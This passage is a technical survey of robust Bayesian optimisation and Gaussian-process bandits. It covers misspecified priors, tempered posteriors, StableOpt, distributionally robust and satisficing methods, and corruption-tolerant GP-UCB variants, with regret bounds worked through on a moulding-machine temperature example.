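In the Bayesian version of the theory, a learner with the wrong settings uses a different prior from the one that generates the objective. The relevant loss is then an average over objectives. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound it for Thompson sampling, which bases each choice on a random draw from the posterior. Let $P$ be the true prior and $P'$ the learner's. Their total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If the values of an objective never differ by more than 1, the wrong prior changes the expected total reward over $T$ rounds by at most

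$$2T^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

The bound contains $T^2$ because the choices under the two priors can first differ in any of $T$ rounds, and the learner may then lose up to 1 in every remaining round. In each round, the posteriors under the two priors differ on average by at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$, which limits the chance that the wrong prior leads to a different choice. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for the worst priors the bound is tight up to a constant. The argument also works for other algorithms whose choices change only slightly when the posterior does. It fails for a rule that always picks an option to which the prior gives any chance of being best.

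The result suits short tasks, such as recommending articles to a new reader after learning a prior from earlier readers. With 20 rounds and a distance of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.8. With 10,000 rounds, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.00005.

It does not help with a wrong length scale on a continuous range, because total variation is too strict a measure of distance for this kind of error. Two Gaussian processes are at distance 1, the maximum, unless they are mutually absolutely continuous, which requires their kernels to have the same RKHS. Squared-exponential kernels with different length scales have different RKHSs, since a narrow enough peak has a finite norm only under the kernel with the shorter length scale. Even a length scale of 20.1 degrees instead of 20 therefore gives a distance of 1, although it would hardly change the engineer's choices.

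### Tempered posteriors

A more practical response to an overconfident model is to give each measurement less weight. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For a Gaussian process, this is the same as dividing the assumed noise variance by $\alpha$, so $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda/\alpha$. In the earlier example of 99 measurements at one temperature with $\lambda = 1$, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.30. But it also moves the prediction towards the prior mean of zero, from 0.99 to 0.91 times the average reading.

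Li and Luo prove cumulative regret bounds for a fixed $\alpha$ and a family of algorithms that includes expected improvement. Tempering reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise, but another part, which depends on the objective's norm, limits how much this helps. The GP-UCB bound has a similar trade-off. With $\lambda = 1$ at $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 multiplies the factor $\sqrt{2\lambda+1}$ by 2.6. The noise part of the width is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.1}$, so its contribution falls to 0.84 of its earlier value, while the contribution of $B$ grows by a factor of 2.6. $\gamma_T$ also falls, because noisier measurements reveal less, and this reduces both contributions.

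In a one-dimensional illustration, an algorithm that takes each measurement where an improvement is most probable searched a function with two equal peaks of 0.929. After 10 rounds, the run with $\alpha = 0.1$ had a best reading of 0.968, which noise had pushed above the true maximum. The runs with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$ had reached only about 0.82. This is a single example, and the regret theorem does not cover the version of the algorithm used here.

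Li and Luo also propose lowering $\alpha$ when prediction errors exceed the model's stated uncertainty and raising it as predictions improve. They leave a regret bound for this rule as an open problem. The rule responds only to errors at inputs the learner has measured, so a peak in an unexplored region does not trigger it. Tempering also cannot raise $\sigma$ above its prior value of 1. At inputs far from all measurements, $\sigma$ is already close to 1, so tempering does not correct for a norm bound that is too small.

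## StableOpt: choosing an input that may be shifted before use

A drifting thermostat causes a loss even when the kernel, the norm bound and every reading are correct. In *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018) asked which input a learner should report if an adversary may shift it before use. Their algorithm, StableOpt, has a bound on the number of measurements it needs. The adversary can stand for anything that moves the input, including random drift, because the guarantee covers the worst shift. The engineer can hold the machine at any temperature exactly during the search, and the shift happens only afterwards, when the machine is in use.

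### The highest worst value

Let the perturbation radius $\rho$ be the largest possible shift. The best input is now the one whose worst value within this radius is highest:

$$x^*_\rho \in \arg\max_x\;\min_{|u|\le\rho} f(x+u).$$

The $\rho$-regret of an input is the worst value near $x^*_\rho$ minus the worst value near that input. It is a form of simple regret.

Suppose the dial on the moulding machine moves in steps of 3 degrees and the temperature can end up one step too high or too low, so $\rho = 3$. The objective has a narrow peak at 231 degrees and a lower, broader one at 201. The table shows the true shares of usable parts around both peaks and the confidence intervals a learner might have partway through the search.

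| Temperature | True share | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| 201 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| 204 | 0.87 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| 228 | 0.88 | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| 231 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| 234 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.96 |

An engineer who sets 231 degrees may get only 0.70, while 201 degrees gives at least 0.86. The $\rho$-regret of 231 degrees is therefore 0.16. GP-UCB looks for the highest value of $f$, so it concentrates on 231, and more data only reinforce that choice. Its regret bound is still correct, but it limits ordinary regret, which is the wrong measure for this engineer because it assumes the temperature doesn't shift. By that measure, 201 degrees has a regret of 0.07 per round and 231 degrees has none.

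### The algorithm

StableOpt uses the same confidence intervals as GP-UCB. Write $\mathrm{ucb}$ and $\mathrm{lcb}$ for their upper and lower ends, $\mu_{t-1} \pm \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}$. Each round has three steps:

1. For every input $x$, find the lowest upper bound within $\rho$ of it. Choose the input $\tilde x_t$ for which this number is highest.
2. Among the inputs within $\rho$ of $\tilde x_t$, find the one with the lowest lower bound, and measure there.
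3. Add the measurement to the data and update the model.

For each of the inputs $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_T$, StableOpt takes the smallest lower bound at any point within $\rho$ of that input, using the bounds it had when it chose the input. At the end, it reports the input for which this value is largest.

In the table, the lowest upper bound within 3 degrees of 231 is 0.91, and the lowest within 3 degrees of 201 is 0.90. Suppose it is below 0.90 for every other input. StableOpt then chooses 231 and measures at 234, where the lower bound is only 0.60. If the new reading narrows the interval at 234 to between 0.66 and 0.76, the lowest upper bound for 231 drops to 0.76. StableOpt next chooses 201 and measures at 198.

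Like GP-UCB, the first step uses upper bounds to draw the learner to regions it has hardly measured. With lower bounds, the learner would stay with the first acceptable region it found, because lower bounds are always low in unexplored regions.

The second step has to find the worst input near $\tilde x_t$, and choosing the lowest upper bound would select the wrong one. The lowest upper bound near 231 degrees is at 228, where the learner already knows the value well. Measuring there again would lower the figure for 231 towards 0.88, the true value at 228. Further measurements around 201 would lower the figure for 201 towards 0.86. The learner would therefore settle on 231 and never measure at 234, assuming that readings at 228 and 231 reveal little about the value at 234. The lower bound at 234 is low because the value there could be poor, so StableOpt measures there to check.

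### How many measurements it needs

The proof follows the one for GP-UCB. Suppose the confidence intervals hold, and let $u_t$ be the shift from $\tilde x_t$ to the input that StableOpt measures. StableOpt chooses $\tilde x_t$ to maximise the lowest upper bound over all allowed shifts, so the best achievable worst value is at most that lowest bound, which is at most $\mathrm{ucb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t + u_t)$. It chooses $u_t$ to minimise the lower bound, so the true worst value near $\tilde x_t$ is at least $\mathrm{lcb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t + u_t)$. The $\rho$-regret of $\tilde x_t$ is therefore at most the width of the confidence interval at the measured input, $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(\tilde x_t + u_t)$.

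StableOpt measures at exactly this input, so the usual limit on the sum of standard deviations applies. The reporting rule picks the round with the best lower bound, and that round is at least as good as the average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reported input has a $\rho$-regret of at most

$$\beta_T\sqrt{\frac{C\gamma_T}{T}}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+s^{-2})},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Put differently, an accuracy of $\Delta$ requires $T \ge C\beta_T^2\gamma_T/\Delta^2$.

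At the reference numbers, the bound is $5\times\sqrt{25/10{,}000} = 0.25$, the same as the average loss per round in the bound for GP-UCB. This is too loose to rule out 231 degrees in the example, which has a $\rho$-regret of 0.16. An accuracy of 0.16 takes about 24,400 measurements. With the constants included and $B = s = 1$, the bound at 10,000 rounds is about 1.4, which is uninformative. The radius $\rho$ does not appear in the bound. A larger $\rho$ lowers the best achievable worst value, but it does not increase the number of measurements the theorem requires to get close to that value.

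Bogunovic and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do with many fewer measurements when the kernel is squared-exponential. In $d$ dimensions, reaching accuracy $\Delta$ on every function in the class requires at least order

$$\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}\Big(\ln\frac{B}{\Delta}\Big)^{d/2}\ \text{(squared-exponential)}, \qquad \frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}\Big(\frac{B}{\Delta}\Big)^{d/\nu}\ \text{(Matérn)}.$$

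The hard functions for StableOpt are flat except for one narrow valley of depth $2\Delta$. The proof for ordinary regret uses a narrow peak instead, which would not work here because the adversary can always shift the input off it. The adversary can push any input within $\rho$ of the valley into it, so the learner has to know roughly where the valley is. If the valley can lie in $M$ places, and telling it from noise takes about $s^2/\Delta^2$ measurements in each, the learner needs about $M s^2/\Delta^2$ measurements in total. The proof requires the learner to succeed with probability very close to one, a condition that Cai and Scarlett later relaxed.

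With $\Delta = 0.05$, $B = s = 1$ and two dimensions, the lower bound for the squared-exponential kernel is about 1,200 measurements, and the theorem for StableOpt requires about 32,000, omitting constants and smaller logarithmic factors. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$, the lower bound is about 4,400. With the growth rate for $\gamma_T$ known in 2018, the upper bound gives no guarantee in this case, because $\beta_T^2\gamma_T$ grows faster than $T$. With the sharper rate, it gives about 1.2 million. The gap between the bounds comes from a loose factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ in the confidence width rather than from the shifts, and the same factor affects the standard bound for GP-UCB.

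### Experiments and variants

Bogunovic and colleagues compared StableOpt with four simpler methods. GP-UCB ignores the shift. MaxiMin-GP-UCB chooses $\tilde x_t$ as StableOpt does but measures at $\tilde x_t$ itself. The other two use StableOpt's reporting rule, but one measures at random points and the other where GP-UCB would. All the methods with confidence intervals used a width of 2 instead of the width from the theory, which was too cautious, so the theorem does not cover these runs.

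The first test used a two-dimensional polynomial with several peaks and let the input shift by up to 0.5. The function's highest value is 20.82, but a shift from that peak can lower it to −22.34. The best worst-case value is −4.33, at a different input, so reporting the highest peak gives a worst case about 18 lower than necessary. Over 100 runs of 100 rounds, StableOpt did much better than the other methods, which in later rounds reported inputs close to the highest peak. All methods were helped by kernel settings fitted to 500 values of the function, taken only where it exceeded −15.

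The second test used 2,024 chlorophyll measurements that an autonomous boat took along a vertical section of Lake Zürich. The task was to find a rectangle of fixed size in which even the lowest concentration is high. In the early rounds, choosing measurements with GP-UCB and reporting with the stable rule gave the best results. By the end of the 120 rounds, only StableOpt reported a nearly optimal rectangle. Measuring near high values helps at first because a good region usually contains some of them, but it leaves the region's edges unexamined.

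The same theorem covers other problems if the distance is defined in an unusual way. Suppose the share of usable parts also depends on the moisture of the plastic, which the engineer can set in the workshop but not in the factory. If the distance ignores moisture and $\rho$ is zero, the adversary can pick any moisture level but cannot change the temperature. StableOpt then looks for the temperature that gives the best result at its own worst moisture level. A second variant limits the adversary to moisture levels near an estimate. In a third, the inputs form groups, and the learner looks for the group whose worst input gives the best result.

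Bogunovic and colleagues tested the first variant on a simulated robot that pushes an object towards one of two possible targets. StableOpt beat the alternatives after the very early rounds. They tested the group variant on film ratings from 943 users, with the films divided into 80 groups. The aim was to find a group in which the user would like every film. Of the three methods tested, only StableOpt found the best group. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) presents StableOpt as a way to find production recipes that tolerate small deviations in operating conditions.

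### No protection against corrupted scores

The theorem assumes that the objective is in the kernel class, that the learner knows $\rho$ and the distance, and that the readings contain only Gaussian noise. StableOpt guards against an adversary that shifts the chosen input, but not against false readings, because its confidence intervals have no allowance for corruption, unlike those of the algorithms built for corrupted observations.

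A broad bad region can look good after a single false reading. Suppose a machine has only three settings, 201, 231 and 261 degrees, and the temperature may be off by up to 3 degrees. The true shares are about 0.88, 0.76 and 0.60. The engineer uses a length scale of 20 degrees and subtracts 0.80 from each share. With $B = 0.25$ and noiseless measurements, the confidence width is 0.25. The engineer measures each setting once, but a fault in the counter changes the reading at 261 degrees from 0.60 to 0.97.

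The model assumes that the share changes slowly with temperature, so it extends the false reading to neighbouring temperatures. The lowest lower bound within 3 degrees of 261 becomes 0.93. A function with a norm of 0.23 fits all three readings, so they give the engineer no reason to suspect a fault. In the next round, StableOpt chooses 261 and measures at 258, where the uncorrupted reading is 0.60. But the theorem's reporting rule uses the lower bound from the time of the choice, which stays at 0.93 for 261. No other setting can exceed this, since the uncorrupted readings at 201 and 231 keep the bounds for those settings at or below 0.88 and 0.76. The algorithm therefore reports 261 degrees however long the search continues, and the engineer loses about 0.27 compared with 201.

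In their experiments, Bogunovic and colleagues used the latest data to compute the lower bounds that determine which input to report. With that rule, the correct reading at 258 would lower the bound for 261 to 0.60, and the algorithm would report 201. Neither rule helps if the fault raises every reading near 261, because the worst value within the radius is then false too.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

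StableOpt prepares for the worst shift even if that shift is very rare. Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization*, proposed a compromise between the worst case and the average. The objective is now $f(x,c)$, where $c$ is a context that the learner does not control, such as the moisture of the plastic. The learner has a reference distribution $P$ for the context, for example from last month's deliveries, and assumes that the true distribution lies within a margin $r$ of it. The goal is the input with the highest average value under the worst distribution within that margin:

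$$\max_x\;\min_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\,f(x,c).$$

The distance $d$ is the maximum mean discrepancy. It is the largest difference between a function's means under two distributions, over all functions with norm at most 1 in the RKHS of a second kernel, defined on the contexts.

The algorithm, DRBO, replaces $f$ in this formula with the upper confidence bound and chooses the best input before the context is drawn. Its regret bound is the usual one for GP-UCB plus $2B'rT$, where $B'$ measures how sensitive the average value can be to a change in the distribution. With $B' = 1$, $r = 0.05$ and the reference value $T = 10{,}000$, the extra term is 1,000. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that such a term is unavoidable without further assumptions. For example, if all the plastic that arrives during the search is dry, the engineer never learns how the machine performs with damp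 plastic, and so cannot tell which temperature is robust to it.

The extra term shrinks or disappears in two cases. If the contexts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the learner can use the contexts seen so far as the reference. The margin then shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, and the extra term is of order $B'\sqrt T$. At the reference numbers, $B'\sqrt T$ is 100, but the constants in the theorem raise the term to about 3,500. If the learner has a simulator and can choose the context too, it measures the chosen input at the context where the model is most uncertain, and the extra term disappears.

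One experiment used hourly wind-power data from 2013 and 2014. A supplier commits to an amount of energy, earns 1 for each committed unit it delivers and 0.1 for each surplus unit, and pays 5 for each unit it fails to deliver. StableOpt's commitments were too cautious to earn much. It also had high regret on the objective that DRBO is designed to optimise, though that comparison favours DRBO.

DRBO solves a convex optimisation problem over all contexts for every candidate input, so it suits only small sets of contexts. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with φ-divergences* (2022) reduces this computation by using other measures of distance between distributions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context* (2025) extends the regret analysis to continuous contexts, using a distance based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution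 into another.

### Robust satisficing

Both approaches need a number that the engineer may not know, either the radius $\rho$ or the margin $r$. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, replace it with a threshold $\tau$, a result that would be good enough. In their example of insulin dosing, patients estimate the carbohydrates in a meal with errors whose distribution is hard to specify, but doctors know which range of blood glucose is safe.

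The learner then looks for the input with the lowest fragility. An input's fragility is the smallest $\kappa \ge 0$ such that its average value is at least $\tau - \kappa r$ under every distribution of contexts, where $r$ is that distribution's distance from the reference. The learner therefore does not have to guess a margin. The algorithm, RoBOS, computes fragility from upper confidence bounds and picks the input with the lowest result. The theory requires that some input reach $\tau$ on average under the reference distribution.

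Saday and colleagues prove two bounds. The first compares the learner in each round with $\tau - \kappa r_t$, where $\kappa$ is the lowest achievable fragility and $r_t$ is the actual distance in that round. This regret is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ whatever the distances are. The second compares the learner with $\tau$ itself and adds $B'\sum_t r_t$, so it grows with the distances even though the learner does not need to know them. The first bound looks stronger only because its benchmark falls as the distance grows.

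In a synthetic test, DRBO found the right input when its margin was exactly correct, but settled on wrong ones when the margin was three times too large or too small. RoBOS found the right input without a margin. In simulated insulin dosing, DRBO did better than RoBOS when its margin was exactly correct and worse when it was too large or too small.

*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025), from the same group, considers an adversary that also shifts the input during the search, with the learner observing the shifted input. AdveRS-1 minimises fragility, now measured per unit of shift. AdveRS-2 looks for the input with the largest critical radius, the distance within which every value is at least $\tau$. In the earlier example, with $\tau = 0.85$, the critical radius is less than 3 degrees at 231 degrees and at least 3 degrees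 at 201 degrees.

If no shift exceeds the largest critical radius of any input, AdveRS-2's total shortfall below $\tau$ is of order $\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, or 2,500 at the reference numbers. AdveRS-1 does not need that condition, but its bound has an extra term, $B$ times the sum of the shifts. The theorem measures shifts by the kernel, so with a length scale of 20 degrees, a shift of 3 degrees counts as 0.15. For $B = 0.5$, such a shift in every round adds about 750 over 10,000 rounds. Saday and colleagues prove that on some problems no algorithm can avoid this term.

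They also tested StableOpt with the wrong radius, on a variant of the polynomial from the 2018 experiments. With a radius half or four times the true one, its shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while AdveRS-2 reached the threshold $\tau$. When they made the shifts so large that no input could guarantee reaching $\tau$, every method's shortfall grew at a steady rate. In a second insulin simulation, StableOpt with the correct radius performed best.

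A threshold is easier to choose than a radius when the application supplies one, but it can still be too high or too low. If it is too high, no input reaches it even without a shift. If it is too low, the learner can satisfy the guarantee with an input that is worse than the best available, so an engineer who sets $\tau = 0.80$ might not find the temperature that guarantees 0.86.

*Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues, 2026) combines the goal of AdveRS-2 with the setting of StableOpt, in which the learner controls the inputs exactly during the search. Its algorithm, MRSBO, draws random functions from the posterior and finds, for each, the input that can move furthest in every direction before the value drops below $\tau$. It then measures where the result should be most informative about that input and how far it can move. Many of these measurements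 fall near the edge of the acceptable region. AdveRS-2 measures more often inside the region and did much worse in the experiments, even when it was given the largest possible shift. MRSBO has no regret bound, so a learner who wants a theorem for this goal still has to use AdveRS-2.

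## Corrupted observations with a limited total size

Suppose the operator of the moulding machine prefers to run it at 201 degrees and sometimes records too few usable parts at 231. The machine runs at the temperature the engineer chose, and the objective lies in the kernel class, but some of the recorded counts are false. In *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Bogunovic and colleagues bound the regret when an adversary alters the observations and the total size of the alterations is limited.

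### The adversary and its budget

Each round has three steps:

1. From its past inputs and the readings it received, the learner settles on a probability distribution over the inputs.
2. The adversary sees this distribution. It also knows the objective, all earlier inputs and the earlier readings as they were before corruption. It then fixes a corruption $c_t(x)$ for every input $x$.
3. The learner draws $x_t$ from its distribution and observes $f(x_t) + \eta_t + c_t(x_t)$.

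The objective and every corruption lie between $-B_0$ and $B_0$. The corruption budget $C$ limits the total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \max_x |c_t(x)| \le C.$$

Because of the maximum, the largest change the adversary has prepared for any reading counts against the budget, whether or not the learner measures there. If the operator plans to take 0.5 off any reading at 231 degrees this hour, this uses 0.5 of the budget even if the engineer draws 201. The regret still refers to the true values $f(x_t)$. Using the corrupted values instead would change it by at most $2C$.

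Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced the model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, for a learner with $K$ separate options and no kernel. One of their examples is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly searches for terms that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the platform stops showing it. They also measure the total corruption of each option separately, which gives a bound for each option that depends only on the corruption of that option and of the best one. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) describes later extensions of the model to options that the learner compares in pairs, options linked in a graph and groups of cooperating learners.

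### How GP-UCB abandons the best input

Bogunovic and colleagues illustrate the danger in their paper's only experiment, which uses a function with a global maximum and a lower local one. The adversary subtracts a third of the maximum value from every reading near the global maximum until it has used up a budget of 3.5. In the 50-round run, GP-UCB stops measuring near the global maximum early on and then measures only near the local one, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm that allows for corruption continues to consider the region around the global maximum and finds that maximum once the budget is used up.

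A smaller example shows why GP-UCB does not recover. Suppose the machine has two settings, 201 and 231 degrees, with true shares of 0.88 and 0.95, and the readings have no noise. The engineer subtracts 0.80 from each share, sets $\lambda = 1$ and a fixed confidence width of 0.5, and uses a length scale of 5 degrees, so that readings at one setting barely affect the estimate at the other. The operator changes the first two readings at 231 from 0.95 to 0.45, which uses a corruption budget of 1, and alters nothing afterwards. The upper confidence bound for 231 is then a share of about 0.86. The bound for 201 falls towards 0.88 as readings accumulate there, but never below it. GP-UCB therefore never measures at 231 again, so it gets no honest readings there to outweigh the false ones. It loses 0.07 per round, or about 700 over 10,000 rounds.

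With a longer length scale, a few false readings can discredit a whole region in this way.

### A wider interval when the budget is known

If the engineer knows $C$, the remedy is to widen the confidence intervals, as for a known model error. The corruptions shift the posterior mean at $x$ by at most $C\sigma_{t-1}(x)/\sqrt\lambda$, so Bogunovic and colleagues run GP-UCB with the width $\beta_t + C/\sqrt\lambda$. In the example with two settings, the width rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and 231 degrees remains a candidate after the two false readings. The algorithm then chooses 201 degrees at most about 460 times, for a total regret of about 32 instead of 700.

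With the new width, the usual derivation gives, for $\lambda = 1$,

$$R_T \le 2(\beta_T + C)\sqrt{4T\gamma_T},$$

which is the usual bound plus a term of order $C\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$. At the reference numbers, each unit of corruption adds 500. A budget of $C = 10$ costs 5,000, for a total of 7,500 with the usual 2,500. At $C = 20$ the corruption term alone reaches 10,000, and from there on the bound is uninformative whatever the other term is. A budget of 20 is small. The adversary could spend it on 20 completely false readings out of 10,000, or on an average error of 0.002. With the constants included, each unit costs 2,000, and the limit is $C = 5$.

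The method also applies when an engineer tests settings in a workshop and reports one at the end. The engineer reports the setting whose lower confidence bound was highest when the algorithm chose it, and its loss is of order $(\beta_T + C)\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$. With $C = 10$, this is 0.75 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.25 without corruption. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 562,500 rounds instead of 62,500.

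The assumed noise variance $\lambda$ matters more here than with uncorrupted readings. Without corruption, the natural choice for $\lambda$ is the variance of the real noise. If that variance is 0.01, a single reading at an otherwise unexplored temperature determines 99% of the prediction there, and the extra width is $10C$. With $\lambda = 1$, the reading determines half of the prediction and the extra width is $C$. With a very large $\lambda$, the data would have almost no effect on the model's predictions. Bogunovic and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ for convenience in the proof and note that other values may work well in practice.

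Some loss proportional to $C$ is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of two options with rewards of 1 and 0. For the first $C$ rounds, the adversary makes both look the same, which takes at most 1 unit of corruption per round. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses $C/2$ on average. Bogunovic and colleagues make the same argument with two functions from the kernel class whose good regions do not overlap. At $C = 10$, this loss is about 5, a thousandth of the 5,000 in the upper bound.

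For separate options, the gap is much smaller. If the learner has measured an option $n$ times, a total corruption of $C$ moves the average by at most $C/n$, and Lykouris and colleagues widen the interval by that amount. The kernel method widens it by $C\sigma$, which is about $C/\sqrt n$ at an input with $n$ measurements. In the example with two settings, the narrower allowance would reduce the number of turns at 201 from about 460 to about 75, and the regret from 32 to about 5. On a continuous range, most inputs have few or no measurements, so the simple average is not available. The allowance $C\sigma$ is valid at every input, but it makes the regret from corruption grow with $\sqrt T$.

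### Many small errors and a few large ones

A budget suits a few large false readings much better than a small error in every round. Suppose every reading is off by up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The budget is then $C = \varepsilon T = 100$, and the corruption term is 50,000. For the same errors, the corresponding term in the analysis of EC-GP-UCB is 500. Bogunovic and Krause point out that the older, budget-based bound is strictly worse in this case.

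The older proof uses the summed size of the errors, 100, where the newer one uses the length of the error vector, $\|c\|_2$, which is at most 1.

A limit on the size of each single error closes most of this gap. If no error exceeds $b$, then $c_t^2 \le b|c_t|$ in every round, and therefore

$$\|c\|_2 \le \sqrt{bC}.$$

With $b = \varepsilon$ and $C = \varepsilon T$, this is $\varepsilon\sqrt T$, the allowance in EC-GP-UCB. The corruption model also limits each corruption, to at most $B_0$. An engineer who knows $C$ and $B_0$ could therefore use the extra width $\sqrt{B_0C/\lambda}$ whenever $C$ is larger than $B_0$, although the theorem does not. The same derivation would then give a corruption term of order $\sqrt{B_0C\gamma_TT}$. At the reference numbers with $B_0 = 1$, this term would be about 1,580 instead of 5,000 for a budget of $C = 10$, and it would reach 10,000 at $C = 400$ instead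 of $C = 20$.

### Fast-Slow GP-UCB

The algorithm with the wider interval explores as if the total corruption were $C$, even when no reading is corrupted. An engineer who sets $C = 10$ as a precaution gets a bound of 7,500 instead of 2,500. Bogunovic and colleagues therefore looked for an algorithm whose bound is the usual one when no reading is corrupted and otherwise grows in proportion to $C$. They adapted another idea of Lykouris and colleagues, which is to run two copies of the learner and expose one of them to only a small part of the corruption.

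Each copy of Fast-Slow GP-UCB keeps its own data and, for every input, the tightest confidence bounds it has had so far. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. With probability $1/C$, it uses the slow copy. It measures where that copy's upper bound is highest, computed from the latest data and with the confidence width doubled.
2. Otherwise, it uses the fast copy. For every input, it takes the lower of the two copies' upper bounds at the normal width, and it measures where this number is highest.
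3. If the fast copy's upper bound at any input is below the slow copy's lower bound, it gives up the two copies and runs the algorithm for known $C$ from then on, with all the data.

The fast copy uses the ordinary width $\beta_t$, while the slow copy needs a small allowance for corruption. In each round, the adversary fixes its corruption before the learner decides which copy to use, and the learner uses the slow copy with probability $1/C$. The expected total corruption reaching the slow copy over the whole run is therefore at most $C \times 1/C = 1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total is at most $3 + B_0\ln(1/\delta)$, whatever $C$ is. The theorem sets the allowance at $3 + B_0\ln(5/\delta)$, which is 6.9 for $\delta = 0.1$ and $B_0 = 1$. This is only a little smaller than an allowance of $C$ when $C$ is 10, but far smaller when $C$ is 1,000.

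Suppose the operator's false readings lead the fast copy to favour a poor temperature. Once the slow copy's upper bound for that temperature falls below its lower bound for some better one, the fast copy cannot choose the poor temperature again, because it uses the lower of the two copies' upper bounds. If the false readings instead make the best temperature look poor, the fast copy's upper bound for it will eventually fall below the slow copy's lower bound. Without false readings, both copies' intervals contain the true value with high probability, so a gap between the intervals indicates corruption, and the third step responds to it.

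The slow copy uses the doubled width because it also has to rule out poor inputs in a limited number of turns. With the normal width, a poor input's upper bound could stay just below the true maximum, so the slow copy would always choose a better input and never learn enough about the poor one to exclude it. Suppose the best temperature has a share of 0.95 and a poor one has 0.55. After enough turns, the slow copy chooses an input whose doubled interval lies between 0.91 and 0.99. Since it did not choose the poor temperature, that temperature's doubled upper bound is at most 0.99. If the bound is below 0.91, the slow copy can exclude the temperature. If it is 0.91 or more, the doubled interval is at least 0.36 long, because its lower end is at most 0.55. Returning to the normal width lowers the upper end by a quarter of this length, or at least 0.09. The upper end is then at most 0.90, which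 is below 0.91, so the slow copy can exclude the temperature in this case too.

The theorem covers both cases. Leaving out terms in $B_0$ and $\delta$, the regret is of order

$$B\sqrt{\gamma_TT} + \gamma_T\sqrt T$$

if the readings are honest, and at most $(1+C)\ln(T/\delta)$ times this if they are not. The factor $C$ arises because the fast copy has about $C$ turns for each turn of the slow one, and it may repeat a mistake in all of them until the slow copy corrects it.

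At the reference numbers, the bound for honest readings stays at 2,500 whatever $C$ the engineer enters. The bound for corrupted readings reaches 10,000 at $C = 3$, even with the logarithm set to 1. But the proof contains a better result for the fast copy. After $n$ turns, the slow copy has ruled out all inputs whose loss exceeds a multiple of $\beta_T\sqrt{\gamma_T/n}$. By round $t$, it has had about $t/C$ turns, so the fast copy's loss per round is at most a multiple of $\beta_T\sqrt{C\gamma_T/t}$. Summing this over all rounds gives $\sqrt C$ times the usual bound instead of $C$ times, plus a term of order $B_0C$. Bogunovic and colleagues round $\sqrt C$ up to $C$ to simplify the formula, since the bound for the third step contains $C\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$ anyway.

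The constants are far too large for either version to be informative in practice. With $\delta = 0.1$, $C = 10$ and a width of 5, the proof's bound for the fast copy alone is about 4.6 million.

### Layers for an unknown budget

An engineer seldom knows $C$, the limit on how much an operator will falsify in total. So that the algorithm doesn't need $C$, Lykouris and colleagues replaced the two copies with a series of layers, and Bogunovic and colleagues did the same for kernels. In each round, the algorithm uses layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ runs from 1 to $\lceil\log_2T\rceil$. If $T$ is 10,000, there are 14 layers. The first is used in about 5,000 rounds and the fourth in about 625, and the last may not be used at all.

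A layer is reliable if $2^\ell \ge C$, because the expected total corruption it encounters is then at most 1. With $C = 10$, the fourth layer is the first reliable one, but the algorithm does not need to know which layer this is. All layers use the same allowance for corruption, and each keeps a list of the inputs that could still be the best. When a layer drops an input, all faster layers drop it too. If the first three layers are wrong about a temperature, the fourth eventually corrects them. Until then, the first three together take about 14 turns for every turn the fourth takes.

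False readings can also lead a fast layer to drop every input from its list. On that layer's turn, the algorithm lets the next slower layer with a non-empty list choose the input and does not add the reading to any layer's data. The lists can have irregular shapes, so finding the highest upper bound within one may be hard in practice, but the theorem assumes the learner finds it exactly.

The theorem again gives $(1+C)\ln(T/\delta)$ times the usual bound, with slightly larger logarithmic terms. This version never switches to the algorithm for known $C$, so its proof does not require rounding $\sqrt C$ up to $C$. The table shows all the bounds at the reference numbers, with $B_0 = 1$ and logarithms set to 1.

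| Budget $C$ | Known $C$, theorem | Known $C$, width $\sqrt{B_0C}$ | Unknown $C$, theorem | Unknown $C$, from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 3,620 | 15,000 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 7,500 | 4,080 | 27,500 | 10,400 |
| 20 | 12,500 | 4,740 | 52,500 | 13,700 |
| 100 | 52,500 | 7,500 | 252,500 | 27,600 |

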